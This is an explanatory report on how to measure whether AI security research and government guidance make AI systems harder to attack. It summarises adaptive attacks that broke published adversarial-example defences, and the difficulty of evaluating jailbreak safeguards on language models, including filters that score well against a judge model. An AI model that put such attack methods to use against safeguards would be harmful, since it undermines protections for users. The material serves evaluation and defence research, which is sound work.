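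The comparison with the best ordinary model is a little unfair, since the defended models often use older designs. When Bunzel matched each defended CIFAR-10 model with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design, the average loss of clean accuracy fell from 12.0 points to 7.6. The results are worse on harder tasks. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of larger photographs, the defended models average 46.7% robust accuracy, even though under the rules the attacker may change each pixel only half as much.

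### Retesting published defences

AutoAttack tries the same methods on every model, but a real attacker might be adaptive, meaning they know the defence and change the attack to suit it. A defence that stops only attackers who don't know about it will stop working soon after it becomes popular.

Two studies, now several years old, re-examined published defences in this way. In the first, Anish Athalye, Carlini and David Wagner tested the defences that appeared at ICLR in 2018. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) recalls that the vast majority did nothing to make the models more robust. The usual attack program calculates which small change to each pixel would most increase the model's error, makes those changes and repeats the calculation. Most of the defences made this calculation misleading, so the program failed to find images that would fool the model. Such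 images still existed, and slightly modified programs found them.

Two years later, Carlini expected to find that things had improved. He and three colleagues picked thirteen defences that looked interesting, all from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS papers, and designed attacks tailored to them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that they got past all thirteen.

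According to Carlini, ten of the thirteen papers included their own adaptive attack, which few researchers had attempted before. But those attacks were too weak, and the defences mostly failed for the same reason as in 2018, even though several of the papers had argued at length that their defences did not have this fault.

All thirteen defences failed, which is a poor result for papers that had passed review at the most selective conferences, but they were not chosen at random, so it is not a failure rate for the whole field. RobustBench also lists a defence from ICCV 2019 with a robust accuracy of 0.28% and another from ICLR 2020 with 0.26%, so neither works. The standard test, AutoAttack, can also overstate robustness. A defence from NeurIPS 2021 scored 71.3% on it, enough to lead the table until 2024, but a further attack reduced the score to 64.2%.

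Carlini gives three reasons for the poor testing of defences. First, testing a defence properly is hard, and researchers trained in machine learning are not used to thinking like attackers. Second, each of the main conferences was receiving between 50 and 100 papers on defences, so some went to reviewers who could not judge the tests. Third, a researcher who has spent six months on a defence has no reason to try seriously to break it, since success would leave nothing to publish. A ministry that paid for each published defence would make the third problem worse.

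He also complained that reviewers prefer defences said to work against every kind of attacker to modest ones that work in limited circumstances. He asked whether defences are improving but declined to answer. He thought there was a good case that evaluations were improving, if only because researchers now tried to attack their own work.

### Why progress is becoming harder to measure

Most attention has since moved from image classifiers to language models. In *Position*, first posted in February 2025 and published at ICML in 2026, Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Florian Tramèr argue that security problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate in language models than in image classifiers. Carlini and Tramèr also led the 2020 study. The four researchers warn that another decade of work may fail to produce meaningful progress.

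For an image classifier, everyone can agree on what the attacker may do (change each pixel value by up to 8) and what counts as success (a wrong label). Neither is clear for a chatbot, because an attacker can type anything and success means getting a harmful answer, which has no formal definition. Researchers commonly ask a second language model to judge the answers, and its errors can go in either direction. Some judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is useless to a criminal, so a safeguard looks worse than it is. A safeguard can also look better than it is if it is a filter that resembles the judge. Such a filter blocks what the judge would mark as harmful but lets through the harmful answers the judge would miss, so it can get a nearly perfect score without being much use.

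Testers also need to measure how much a safeguard reduces a model's usefulness, since a chatbot that refuses every request would be safe but would help no one. For a system that people use for thousands of purposes, there is no equivalent of clean accuracy, which is a classifier's accuracy on inputs that have not been attacked. Companies change their models without announcing it, so a researcher who gets a different result six months later cannot tell whether the first result was wrong or the model has changed. Human experts often produce the most effective attacks on language models, so a team testing its own defence cannot just run a program like AutoAttack and trust the result.

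Published defences for language models have also failed on retesting.

Rando and colleagues take several objections seriously. One is that the field looks less successful because it has moved from an artificial problem to the real one. The limit of 8 was always a simplification, since real attackers need not respect it. Another is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. The researchers allow that this may be true of typical attacks, but they see little improvement against the strongest ones and doubt that current evaluation methods could track it reliably. Their title denies any progress, which goes further than this argument. If typical attacks fail more often, some people are safer, because not every criminal is an expert.

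### What retesting does to a paper count

A count of papers rises when a defence is published and rises again when another paper refutes it. One study broke thirteen published defences, which makes fourteen papers in total and no defence among them that is known to work. Subtracting refutations from defences would not help much, because one paper refuted all thirteen and the result would still be twelve. The count also doesn't fall when a defence is broken, because the paper stays in the literature and nearly always in the database.

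The count of fourteen publications may be a reasonable measure of knowledge. Engineers who would have relied on any of the thirteen defences now know not to, and later researchers have a worked example of how to test a defence.

### What the Belfast reviewers found by reading

The UK government's science and technology department commissioned *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI* from Queen's University Belfast. Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues screened about 18,000 publications from 2013 to 2023 and analysed 415, of which 323 were academic papers. They left out safety, bias and the use of AI for cyber defence, so their findings concern only the protection of AI systems from deliberate attack.

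The reviewers found no defence that anyone had evaluated "in the wild", meaning in a system in real use, although the field looks healthy by publication count and they describe it as booming. The closest were a handful of studies that used simulators or realistic test rigs. The reviewers also found no evidence that anyone had deployed the academic solutions. Most of the code was a prototype that only experts could use, and nearly all the papers lacked guidance for developers.

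The reviewers thought many papers assumed unrealistic attackers. About 60% of the papers presented white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the model, and 25% assumed the attacker could easily interfere with its training. Most covered only image recognition, where attacks are easiest to generate.

A paper that uses white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows a model's internal details, may overstate the danger to systems in use, since few criminals have those details for a bank's fraud model. White-box attacks are still a strict test of a defence, because a defence that withstands them should also hold against attackers who know less. They are also realistic for models that developers publish for anyone to download, since any attacker can see those models' internal details. Publication counts can't separate papers that use white-box attacks to claim a danger from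 papers that use them to test a defence.

Some defences come with a mathematical proof that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the model's answer. Later research could not break these defences with attacks of the kind the proof covers. The reviewers found that these "certifiable" defences reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs more than other defences do and take several orders of magnitude longer to train, which makes them impractical even for small models.

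The review states its limits. It relied on public sources, so, like the paper counts, it could have missed companies' unpublished defences. It used two academic databases and favoured the leading venues, where reviewers expect theory more than advice on deployment. Its search ended in December 2023, when many organisations had barely begun to use language models. The lack of evidence of deployment then is a weak reason to think there is no deployment in 2026.

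Companies had reasons for not using the research. *Ares* (2022), a paper on simulated contests between attackers and defenders, cites a survey in which most organisations knew about adversarial examples but lacked tools to study or reduce the threat. One response was "This [adversarial ML] looks futuristic".

### The case for the research

Much of this research was not meant to protect a product in the year it was published. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing that Carlini helped to write, lists protection against real attackers as one of three common reasons for studying defences. Another reason is scientific, because changes too small for a person to notice can make a model that normally outperforms people do no better than guessing, which suggests that it makes decisions quite differently from us. A paper that explained why this happens would be valuable even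 if it didn't help protect anyone for ten years.

Attack papers can also help before any defence exists. An organisation that learns from a conference paper that its model is easy to fool can have a person check the model's output, or decide not to use a model for that job. Without the paper, it might have learned of the weakness from a criminal's attack. Rando and colleagues similarly think it is worth demonstrating that a language model can be made to cause harm, even if nobody can say exactly how much. Criminals can also use these papers, but it is hard to judge how often they do, because the Belfast review found few public reports of attacks on deployed systems.

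Some AI security research is now used in practice. The Belfast review lists free tools from IBM, Google and Microsoft that let engineers test their own models by attacking them. These tools mostly find weaknesses and do little to repair them, so a search for deployed defences would miss this use of research. The review also lists Safetensors, Hugging Face's safe file format for storing and distributing models. According to Rando and colleagues, the layered safeguards that companies now put around chatbots have clearly protected users from harmful content, but the complexity and secrecy of these systems prevent outsiders from testing them rigorously.

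Research can take years to show benefits, which is a further reason for patience but can also be used indefinitely to excuse a lack of results. The 2018 model that scored 44.0% used adversarial training, and variations on that method still fill the leaderboard, which nobody could have known in the model's first year. A funder who accepts that benefits take years should say in advance how many years to allow and what evidence would then count against the programme.

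### Evidence that would connect research to practice

Judging whether research makes AI systems harder to attack starts with finding out how many published defences still work when somebody other than their designers attacks them. Suppose a ministry has funded 60 papers on defences. It picks 20 at random and pays independent specialists to design an attack for each, and 4 of the defences survive. The best estimate is that 12 of the 60 work, although with so small a sample the true share could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. Even this rough estimate is a better measure of security than the number of papers.

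Retesting a defence need not take much work. For the 2020 study, four people tested thirteen defences in two months. That is at most eight months of one person's work, or less than three weeks per defence. The four were among the best in the world at this, and a defence for a large language model would probably take longer to test, but retesting would still add little to six months spent building the defence.

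The ministry could then track which products use the surviving defences. A supplier bidding for a government contract could state which defences its system contains, which research they came from and how much they reduce its accuracy. Companies that publish notices of security flaws could say whether a research paper revealed the flaw, when they learned of it and when they fixed it. These records would show whether anyone had used the research, how quickly, and whether the useful papers came from the programme or elsewhere.

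None of this shows that attackers now find the system harder to break. Showing that requires comparing the system with and without the defence, under attack by people who know how the defence works, as expert testers of deployed safeguards try to do. Companies could also learn from real attackers by introducing a defence to some customers earlier than to others and comparing the losses. This comparison would probably make the defence look more effective than it is, because criminals who found the protected customers difficult could move to the rest.

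## How can a government tell who follows its AI security guidance?

Governments and standards bodies try to supply the practical advice that the Belfast reviewers found missing from research papers. They issue guidance, which is documents that tell organisations how to build and run their systems. Before a government can judge whether its guidance works, it has to find out who follows it.

### The main documents

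The *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* deal specifically with protecting AI systems from attack. CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published them in November 2023, and 23 cybersecurity organisations endorsed them. CISA said in its announcement that the Guidelines were mainly for providers of AI systems, including companies that build on another company's model. The British government published its AI Cyber Security Code of Practice in January 2025, and the European standards body ETSI then based a technical standard on it.

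Two other documents are broader, since they also cover risks that don't require an attacker, such as a model becoming less accurate over time. One is the AI Risk Management Framework (January 2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The other is ISO/IEC 42001 (December 2023), from two international standards bodies. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) counts 38 controls in ISO/IEC 42001, grouped under nine objectives.

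An organisation can follow the Guidelines, the British code or NIST's framework without telling anyone. CISA invited people to read the Guidelines but did not ask them to sign anything or report back. NIST's framework has no official certificate, as Anda Bologa noted in a 2026 article for CEPA, a policy institute. A government that wants to count the users of this guidance therefore has to collect the data. Use of ISO/IEC 42001 is easier to track, because private auditors issue certificates to organisations that meet it.

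The guidance also keeps changing. In May 2026 CISA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued joint advice on AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence (NASCUS, *CISA and Partners Release Guidance on Adopting Agentic AI Services*, 2026). A company that adopted the 2023 Guidelines but ignored the 2026 advice could honestly answer yes or no when asked whether it follows the government's guidance on AI security.

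### Six ways to measure uptake

| Method | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Somebody obtained the document | Whether anyone used it; copies that reach firms by other routes |
| Signatories | Who was willing to promise in public | Whether they kept the promise; firms that comply without signing |
| Surveys | What respondents say they do | Firms that do not reply; wrong answers |
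| Certificates | An outside auditor found that a management system met a standard | Firms that do the same without a certificate; parts of the business that the auditor did not examine |
| Audits and technical assessments | What an assessor saw | Firms that decline a visit; changes made afterwards |
| Procurement records | What a contract requires | Whether the supplier does it; firms that do not sell to the government |

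Download counts are the easiest measure to collect but the weakest evidence of use. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, an older guide to computer security in general, had about 1.6 million downloads by October 2021, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022). That figure doesn't show how many organisations downloaded it, because one employee may download it twice and some downloads may come from students. The US Department of Energy had better data for a related toolkit, recording 2,253 downloads by 1,940 organisations. But a company can download a toolkit and never open it, so GAO concluded that the numbers did not provide enough information about adoption.

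Signatures give a government a list of names, so it can later ask each signatory what it did. But when companies sign a pledge, the number of signatories rises that day, before any of them has changed anything. The 23 organisations behind the Guidelines are cybersecurity bodies that endorsed the advice without promising to follow it.

### Looking for users of the Cybersecurity Framework

The longest attempt to measure the uptake of security guidance concerns the Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary framework that NIST published in February 2014 for the owners of critical infrastructure. It has five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), which divide into 108 specific activities. It is the same kind of document as the AI guidance, though it isn't about AI, and federal agencies have had far longer to find out who uses it.

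GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, published in February 2018, found that none of the nine federal agencies responsible for the 16 infrastructure sectors had measured the framework's use. The industry councils that represent the sectors had no measures either. GAO recommended that each agency develop methods for determining how many organisations use the framework and how they use it. Five agencies agreed. The departments of Agriculture, Energy and the Treasury and the Environmental Protection Agency neither agreed nor disagreed.

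GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) reported that, two years later, two of the nine had methods and two more had begun developing them. GAO also interviewed 12 organisations, all of which used the framework fully or partly. This isn't evidence of wide uptake, because GAO picked the 12 from lists of users it had requested from industry bodies. That choice made sense for GAO's purpose, which was to learn how users had fared.

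By November 2021 agencies had determined adoption for three of the 16 sectors, taken first steps in four and done nothing to measure it in nine. The three successes in GAO's 2022 report rest on quite different kinds of evidence:

- **Defence contractors.** The Department of Defense found that about 95% of its contracts, leaving out those for off-the-shelf products, contained a clause requiring suppliers to meet a set of NIST security requirements that it had matched to the framework. This is a record of what the department asked for. In 2019 its own inspector general had found that it did not consistently track whether suppliers complied.
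- **Government facilities.** Federal agencies had to submit reports on how they managed risk. Officials judged 71 of 96 agencies to be at risk or at high risk, partly because they had not adopted elements of the framework. This comes closer to a finding about practice, but it is a judgement of risk and gives no share of adopters.
- **Water.** EPA counted 146 adopters among 264 utilities eligible for voluntary assessments, or 55%, in a sector with tens of thousands of water systems. GAO gives the same number, 146, for the utilities that had completed an assessment and two follow-ups, so adopting the framework seems to have meant little more than finishing the programme.

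The four sectors that had taken first steps had mostly tried surveys. The Department of Agriculture sent a request to about 350 representatives of food and farming organisations and got too few answers to use. The Department of Transportation sent its survey to ten industry leaders and dozens of federal contacts and got 857 replies. The recipients must have passed it on, so it is hard to say how many organisations saw it and did not answer.

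The agencies gave GAO several reasons for the slow progress. Organisations did not have to adopt the framework or report on it. They lacked money, skilled staff or time, and industry rules hindered some of them. Health officials said that Covid-19 and a rise in ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up data and demand payment, had drawn attention away from measuring adoption. Treasury officials said they had no authority to make banks answer questions.

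Some of these reasons explain why firms don't adopt the framework, but have little to do with counting those that do. A water company with no cybersecurity staff will probably not follow the framework, but an agency can record that as easily as it can record adoption. The lack of authority is a better excuse, because an agency that can't require answers will hear only from firms willing to give them. GAO replied that some agencies had succeeded under the same conditions, citing the water assessments and the transport survey. These show that agencies can collect data, although neither figure describes a whole sector.

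According to GAO's notes as of 2025, eight of the nine agencies had taken action on its 2018 recommendations. The Department of Health and Human Services used a survey of hospitals, and the Department of Energy had a contractor examine strengths and weaknesses in the energy sector. CISA, acting for the Department of Homeland Security, had begun to measure adoption of its own cybersecurity performance goals, which align with NIST's framework, instead of adoption of the framework itself. In January 2025 the Department of Agriculture determined that adoption in its sector was "unknown", because companies had little information and were unwilling to share it. GAO credited the department with greater awareness of the limits of its data.

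As of February 2025 the Treasury had set no date for finishing the work, and in an earlier letter to the department GAO was still asking for methods to determine adoption in financial services. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter of 23 June to the Treasury secretary, does not mention that recommendation. The department had completed four priority recommendations since August 2025 and 28 remained, so the Treasury may have finished the work, or GAO may have chosen to highlight other things. GAO does say in the letter that the department's plan for the sector is out of date and contains no way to measure progress on cybersecurity.

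### What if most firms do not reply?

CISA's survey of small and medium-sized technology businesses in late 2019 had 100 respondents, and 63 of them used the framework, alone or with other guidance. The respondents were spread over eight sectors that CISA wanted to know about. Each sector contains thousands of businesses, but none had more than 40 respondents.

Suppose a government asks all 1,000 firms in a sector whether they follow its guidance on AI security. If 200 reply, 120 of them say yes, and every reply is honest, then 60% of the firms that replied comply. The rate for the whole sector could be anywhere from 12% to 92%, because the government knows nothing about the other 800 firms. If none of them complies, the total is 120 firms, and if all of them do, it is 920.

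In general, if a share *r* of firms replies and a share *p* of the replies are yes, true adoption lies between *rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*). The width of this range, 1 − *r*, depends only on the response rate. Asking 100,000 firms and getting 20,000 replies would leave the same gap of 80 percentage points. A pollster might attach a margin of error of about 7 points to the 60%, but that margin covers only random sampling error, and these 200 firms selected themselves by replying.

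A survey in which 60% of replying firms report compliance implies a sector-wide rate of about 60% if compliant and non-compliant firms are equally likely to reply. Compliant firms are probably more likely to reply, since few managers want to tell a government that they ignored its advice. If compliant firms are twice as likely to reply, about 43% of the sector complies, and if they are three times as likely, about 33% does. A government can't tell from the replies alone which of these assumptions is right.

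More replies do not necessarily make a survey more representative. The International Federation of Standards Users received a record 861 responses to its 2025 survey, but small and medium-sized firms and European organisations dominated them, according to CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025*. Such a survey may describe small European firms well but be a poor guide to American chip makers.

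A better use of money is to pursue some of the firms that did not answer. If officials pick 50 of the 800 silent firms at random, persuade all of them to talk and find that 10 comply, the best estimate is that 160 of the 800 do. Adding the original 120 gives 280 firms, or 28%. With only 50 firms in the sample, the true share could still be anywhere from about 20% to 40%, but that range is far narrower than 12% to 92%. The method depends on getting answers from those 50, and for that an agency may need the legal power that the Treasury said it lacked. One way round this is for a regulator that already inspects banks to add a few questions about AI to its visits, since Treasury officials observed that financial firms concentrate on what their regulators require.

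### When does a firm count as following guidance?

Even with complete replies, the adoption rate would depend on what "adoption" means. If three firms use the Cybersecurity Framework, one might do all 108 activities, another 60 and the third 10. Adoption is then 100% if it means using the framework at all, 67% if it means doing at least half of the activities, and 33% if it means doing all of them. The average share of activities done is 55%. The firm that does 60 may be using the framework as NIST intended, since organisations can set a target that suits their own risks.

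Two of GAO's figures are nearly identical but measure different things. In the Department of Energy's poll of cybersecurity experts at energy companies, 71% of respondents said they had implemented the framework, though some may have done very little. Hospitals that answered a survey had adopted 70.7% of the framework's contents, so it is possible that no hospital had adopted all of it.

The energy figure also depends on what counts as using the framework. Another 23% of respondents used only the department's own model for assessing cybersecurity, which the department had matched to NIST's framework. Counting them raises adoption from 71% to 94%. AI guidance will have the same problem, because a company that follows ETSI's standard will be doing much of what the British code recommends, even if it has never read the code.

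Two honest firms can also read the same sentence differently. The Cybersecurity Framework, for example, includes analysing suspicious events to understand attackers' targets and methods. A firm where somebody glances at the alerts once a week could say that it does this, and so could a firm with a team that investigates every alert. Under AI guidance to monitor their systems, companies could likewise count anything from keeping a log file that nobody opens to having a person read flagged conversations every hour.

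A firm's compliance figure can fall sharply when the assessor asks how well it follows a standard as well as whether it does. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) splits ISO/IEC 42001 into 159 questions and applies them to Meridian, an invented organisation. It reports that 89.9% of the items conformed to the standard, but only 34.3% of those, or about 31% of all items, reached high assurance, a rating that also depends on how mature the practice is. The gap reflects missing evidence of monitoring and improvement, and it does not show that the controls failed. Because Meridian does not exist, the percentages illustrate the effect of a stricter test but are no guide to real companies. The single analyst who wrote the questions could also have divided the standard differently.

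Respondents can also be wrong or dishonest. In the example of 1,000 firms, suppose officials visit 30 of the 120 that said yes and find that 18 comply. That suggests that 72 of the 120 comply. If the firms that said no were right, adding the estimated 160 among the silent firms brings the total to 232, or 23%. The survey's headline figure was 60%, and it took 80 conversations and visits to correct it.

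EPA's assessments of water utilities partly provided this kind of check, since outside assessors worked with each utility. They also show that adoption can be partial. After two follow-ups, the 146 adopters reported carrying out only half of the framework's activities on average, a 32% increase from where they began.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate removes some of these doubts, because an outsider has checked the firm's claim. To get one for ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation hires a private certification body. Certificates typically last three years, with a surveillance audit each year. In 2025 the standards bodies also issued requirements for the auditors, which ISO (2025) says are meant to ensure competence and rigour. AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold certificates, according to CEPA.

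There are still few figures on how many organisations have followed these standards. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for AI applications, calls the evidence of adoption thin because accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a chart of the yearly international count of certificates, covers 16 standards. It shows 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the long-established information security standard, but does not list ISO/IEC 42001. According to Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), the next edition counts certificates that were valid on 31 December 2025, so it won't include any issued in 2026.

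Once ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are counted regularly, yearly changes in the total will need careful interpretation. Certificates for ISO 9001, the quality management standard, rose 76%, from 837,978 in 2023 to 1,474,118 in 2024. But 636,000 organisations probably did not adopt a decades-old standard in one year. ISO (2017) had warned that totals fluctuate with the number of certification bodies that take part in the survey and the number of certificates they report, and a change in reporting is the most likely explanation here too. A government could mistakenly credit its own campaign for a similar jump in AI certificates.

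A count of certificates also needs a denominator. *ISO/IEC 42001*, from Estonia's standards body, EVS, puts the share of EU enterprises that used AI in 2025 at 20%. At that rate, a country with 100,000 enterprises would have 20,000 using AI. If 500 of those had certificates, that would be 0.5% of all enterprises but 2.5% of those using AI. As more firms start to use AI, the share of AI users with certificates could fall even while the number of certificates rises.

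The larger problem is scope, the part of the business that a certificate covers. In November 2024 AWS, Amazon's cloud company, announced a certificate covering four AI services: Amazon Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. It also sold other AI services at the time, such as Rekognition, which analyses images. Auditdata, a Danish company, has a certificate for using AI to support software development, consulting and internal processes, but the certificate does not authorise the labelling of products. A reader told only that Auditdata "is certified" could assume that an auditor had approved the AI in something it sells.

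A certificate's scope can also look too wide. Emirates 24/7's *DIFC becomes first financial centre to achieve ISO/IEC 42001:2023 for AI governance* reports that a certificate held by Dubai's international financial centre covers an "ecosystem" of more than 10,000 registered companies. It is unclear from the article whether an auditor examined how any of those companies use AI. A government could count this certificate as one adopter or as 10,000.

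Companies have a reason to keep the scope of certification small. To certify all ten of its AI systems, a bank would have to collect records from ten teams and pay for a longer audit. To certify only its customer chatbot, it would need records from one team, and it could still tell clients that it is certified. The bank may also leave out its most troublesome system, perhaps one that decides on loans, even though that is the one a regulator would most want audited. Starting with one system is often sensible, since staff can learn from it before they extend the scheme. But the bank adds one certificate to a national count either way, and if its clients are satisfied, nothing pushes it to certify the rest.

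Recording each certification's scope would partly fix this. The bank's entry would then read "one of ten systems", and a ministry could count the systems covered instead of the companies certified. It could also weight each system by the number of people it affects, but it would need the bank's help.

Even a certificate with a wide scope concerns the organisation's management more than its software. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for management systems and does not give technical specifications for individual AI systems. An auditor can confirm that a company assesses risks, assigns responsibility for them and records its decisions without trying to attack its chatbot, so a company can hold a valid certificate while its model remains easy to manipulate.

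The number of certificates can also change because the law changes. In July 2026 the European standards bodies published their first standard designed to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Once the European Commission recognises it, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the relevant parts of the law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that ISO/IEC 42001 does not have this status. A company certified to it will therefore have done much of the same work without the legal benefit. Bologa expects companies to adopt both standards and small suppliers to struggle with the cost. If some of them drop ISO/IEC 42001 to pay for the European standard, the number of certificates will fall even if they protect their AI systems as before.

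## Does following the guidance make AI systems more secure?

An agency that knows who follows its guidance still has to find out whether following it stops attacks. GAO told federal agencies to report how using the Cybersecurity Framework had improved each sector, and by 2022 they had named improvements in two of the 16 sectors. Government facilities had better performance metrics and more standardised information. In the water sector, the 146 utilities that EPA had assessed showed a 32% increase in recommended controls, which are safeguards such as login checks, backups and staff training.

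The 32% is the rise in the average utility's security controls, from roughly 41 of the framework's 108 activities to 54. It doesn't measure any change in attacks. Disconnecting the pumps' control system from the internet, which closes a route for attackers, would add one to the count, and so would writing down who is responsible for security.

The figure also covers only utilities that asked EPA for an assessment. A manager who asks for one probably already intends to improve security and may have the budget to do so. A widely reported attack, such as the one on an American oil pipeline in May 2021 that led to regional fuel shortages, also gives every utility a reason to add safeguards. To know how many of the 13 new activities resulted from the assessments, EPA would need figures for similar utilities that had no assessment. If those utilities went from 41 activities to 48 over the same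 period, the assessments would account for six of the 13.

### From a published standard to fewer attacks

*A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) proposes a way to answer this kind of question. Julia Lane, a professor emerita at New York University, wrote the report under an agreement with NIST, though its views are not necessarily the agency's. She divides the path from developing a standard to achieving its purpose into five stages: inputs, such as experts' time and existing research; activities that use those inputs; outputs, which are the published standards; outcomes, mainly adoption; and goals, such as faster innovation and trustworthy AI systems. The body that writes a standard controls only the first three stages, and Lane warns that counting them is not enough to measure impact.

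Her second requirement is a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the standard, which in practice requires a comparison group. Suppose that 20 of every 100 firms suffered a successful attack in the year before a guideline appeared, and 15 of every 100 adopters did in the year after. Without a comparison group, the guideline seems to have prevented five attacks per 100 adopters. If the rate among comparable firms without the guideline rose to 25, the guideline prevented ten. If their rate fell to 12, the adopters did worse than they might have done without it. The comparison group could also use a different standard, to show which of the two works better.

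When the two groups start from different levels, Lane recommends comparing the change in one with the change in the other, a method called difference in differences. She also wants evaluators to start collecting data before a standard appears, because a starting point is hard to reconstruct years later.

Her worked example is data integration, combining records about the same person from different databases. Comparing every row of one million-row file with every row of another takes a trillion comparisons, so agencies increasingly use AI for it. In the education version, American privacy law restricts access to pupils' records, and with a security standard for AI, states might be confident that they could safely combine those records with earnings data. An evaluator would first count how many more states or local agencies could combine the data. The output would be better information on what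 people earn after different courses, the outcome would be the number of students and parents using it, and the goal would be a workforce with the right skills or higher wages.

This shows how the method works, but it is an odd test for a security standard, because no stage counts thefts or leaks of the combined records. A state could succeed at every stage while its pupils' data became easier to steal. To measure security with this method, a government has to make security the goal.

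Lane presents the approach as a starting point for discussion. Researchers have used it widely in medicine and social policy, but nobody has yet applied it to standards of any kind. Lane also writes that standards developed by consensus with the people who will use them "inevitably increase innovation and greater trust". An evaluation could not assume this, since it is what she wants to test. Trust is also a poor measure of security, because customers may come to trust a certified chatbot that is no harder to manipulate.

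### The chain for one AI guideline

The *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* advise companies to control who can access their models and data. Lane's chain applies to that advice as follows.

| Stage | In this case | Possible evidence | How the chain could break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Staff time and technical knowledge from the agencies | Budgets and staff records | The authors lack experience of running AI systems |
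| Activities | Drafting and consultation | Meetings, comments received | Companies that would use the advice do not take part |
| Output | The published Guidelines | The document itself | Few engineers read it |
| Outcome | Companies restrict access to their models | Inspections of a random sample | Companies write a policy but leave old accounts open |
| Goal | Fewer thefts of models and data | Thefts among adopters and comparable firms | Thieves use a route that access controls do not block |

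The share of companies that read security guidance can be much larger than the share of thefts it prevents. Suppose that 100 companies each face one attempt to steal a model, and that every attempt would succeed without the Guidelines. Sixty companies read the advice, 30 tighten their access controls, 15 of those do it properly, and proper controls stop 40% of attempts. The Guidelines then prevent six of the 100 thefts, even though an agency could accurately report that 60% of companies had read its advice and 30% had acted on it. If the six thieves robbed other companies instead, the total number of thefts would not fall.

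The word "outcome" can hide the difference because sources define it differently. Lane calls adoption an outcome, while an OECD report discussed below classes changes in firms' behaviour as outputs and reserves "outcome" for results such as incidents and harm. EPA's 32% is thus an improvement in outcomes under Lane's definition and in outputs under the OECD's. A minister who reads that "outcomes improved" needs to ask which definition was used.

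Finding a comparison group for public guidance is hard because an agency cannot stop some people from reading a published document. But it can limit who gets help using the guidance. If 400 utilities ask for a free assessment and the agency can do only 200 a year, it can choose the first 200 by lottery and compare them with the other 200, which were just as keen to improve. This avoids the self-selection that makes EPA's figure hard to interpret, and it does not reduce the number of utilities helped that year.

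The lottery would work well for counting controls but might not detect a change in attacks. If 5% of utilities normally suffer a serious break-in each year and the assessments halve that, the agency would expect about ten break-ins in the group without assessments and five in the group with them. Chance alone often produces a gap that size. The agency would need roughly 900 utilities in each group, or several years of data, to have a good chance of detecting the effect.

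Lane accepts that some evaluations will be impossible because there are too few cases or too many other influences. She says randomised trials can be extremely expensive, while evaluations using existing data cost much less. She cites an American task force on shared AI research facilities, which recommended spending $5 million a year on outside evaluation of an organisation with a proposed six-year budget of $2.6 billion, or a little over 1% of that budget. Results can also be slow to appear. Investments in agricultural research most often took 11 to 20 years to pay off, and AI guidance will change several times in such a period. Evaluators therefore tend to settle for early outcomes such as adoption, which again raises the question of whether adoption predicts security.

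### Why adopters may report more incidents

A simpler method is to compare the incidents that adopters and non-adopters report. In the OECD report *New perspectives on measuring cybersecurity*, Lange, Lesher and Benoit (2024) did something close to this with European survey data for 2021. Each of their 92 data points was a group of firms of similar size in one country. They looked at two security practices that should reduce incidents, using strong passwords and controlling which users and devices can reach the firm's network.

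Groups in which more firms took these measures also had more firms reporting incidents. Where the share of firms with network access control was ten percentage points higher, the share reporting an incident was 4.3 points higher. For strong passwords, the difference was 6.5 points. Strong passwords are unlikely to cause break-ins, so these correlations probably don't show the effect of the measures.

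Lange and colleagues consider several explanations for the link. One is that firms tighten their security after suffering an incident, but the researchers doubt that this explains such a strong link. Another is that firms that depend heavily on digital technology have both more to attack and more reason to protect themselves. Accounting for this reduced the 4.3 points to 3.6 and the 6.5 to 4.0, so it explains part of the pattern but leaves much of it unexplained.

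Accounting for the share of firms whose own employees handle security made the biggest difference. The 4.3 points fell to 1.0 and the 6.5 fell to 0.4, both too small to distinguish from zero. The likely reason is that firms with security staff recognise their incidents, while the person filling in the survey at a firm without them may not know that one happened. Larger firms also report more incidents, possibly for the same reason.

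This removes the evidence that safeguards do harm, but it does not show that they help. The two small figures are very uncertain. For ten more points of adoption, the data are consistent with anything from about 0.8 points fewer incidents to 2.8 points more for network access control, and from 2.4 fewer to 3.2 more for passwords. The survey questions add to the uncertainty because they cover attacks, confidential data that employees disclose by accident, and data lost through hardware failure, which strong passwords do not prevent. The survey also leaves out banks and insurers, which are frequent targets.

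A guideline that has no effect can produce the same pattern. Suppose 100 large firms and 100 small firms each have exactly one incident in a year, and large firms notice theirs 50% of the time and small firms 10%. Suppose also that 80 of the large firms and 20 of the small ones adopt the guideline.

| Group | Firms | Firms that report an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Large adopters | 80 | 40 |
| Small adopters | 20 | 2 |
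| **All adopters** | **100** | **42 (42%)** |
| Large non-adopters | 20 | 10 |
| Small non-adopters | 80 | 8 |
| **All non-adopters** | **100** | **18 (18%)** |

Adopters seem to have more than twice as many incidents, although every firm had exactly one. Statisticians call this confounding. The comparison ignores firm size, which affects both who adopts the guidance and who reports incidents. Comparing firms of the same size removes the confounding, since 50% of large firms and 10% of small firms report an incident whether or not they adopt.

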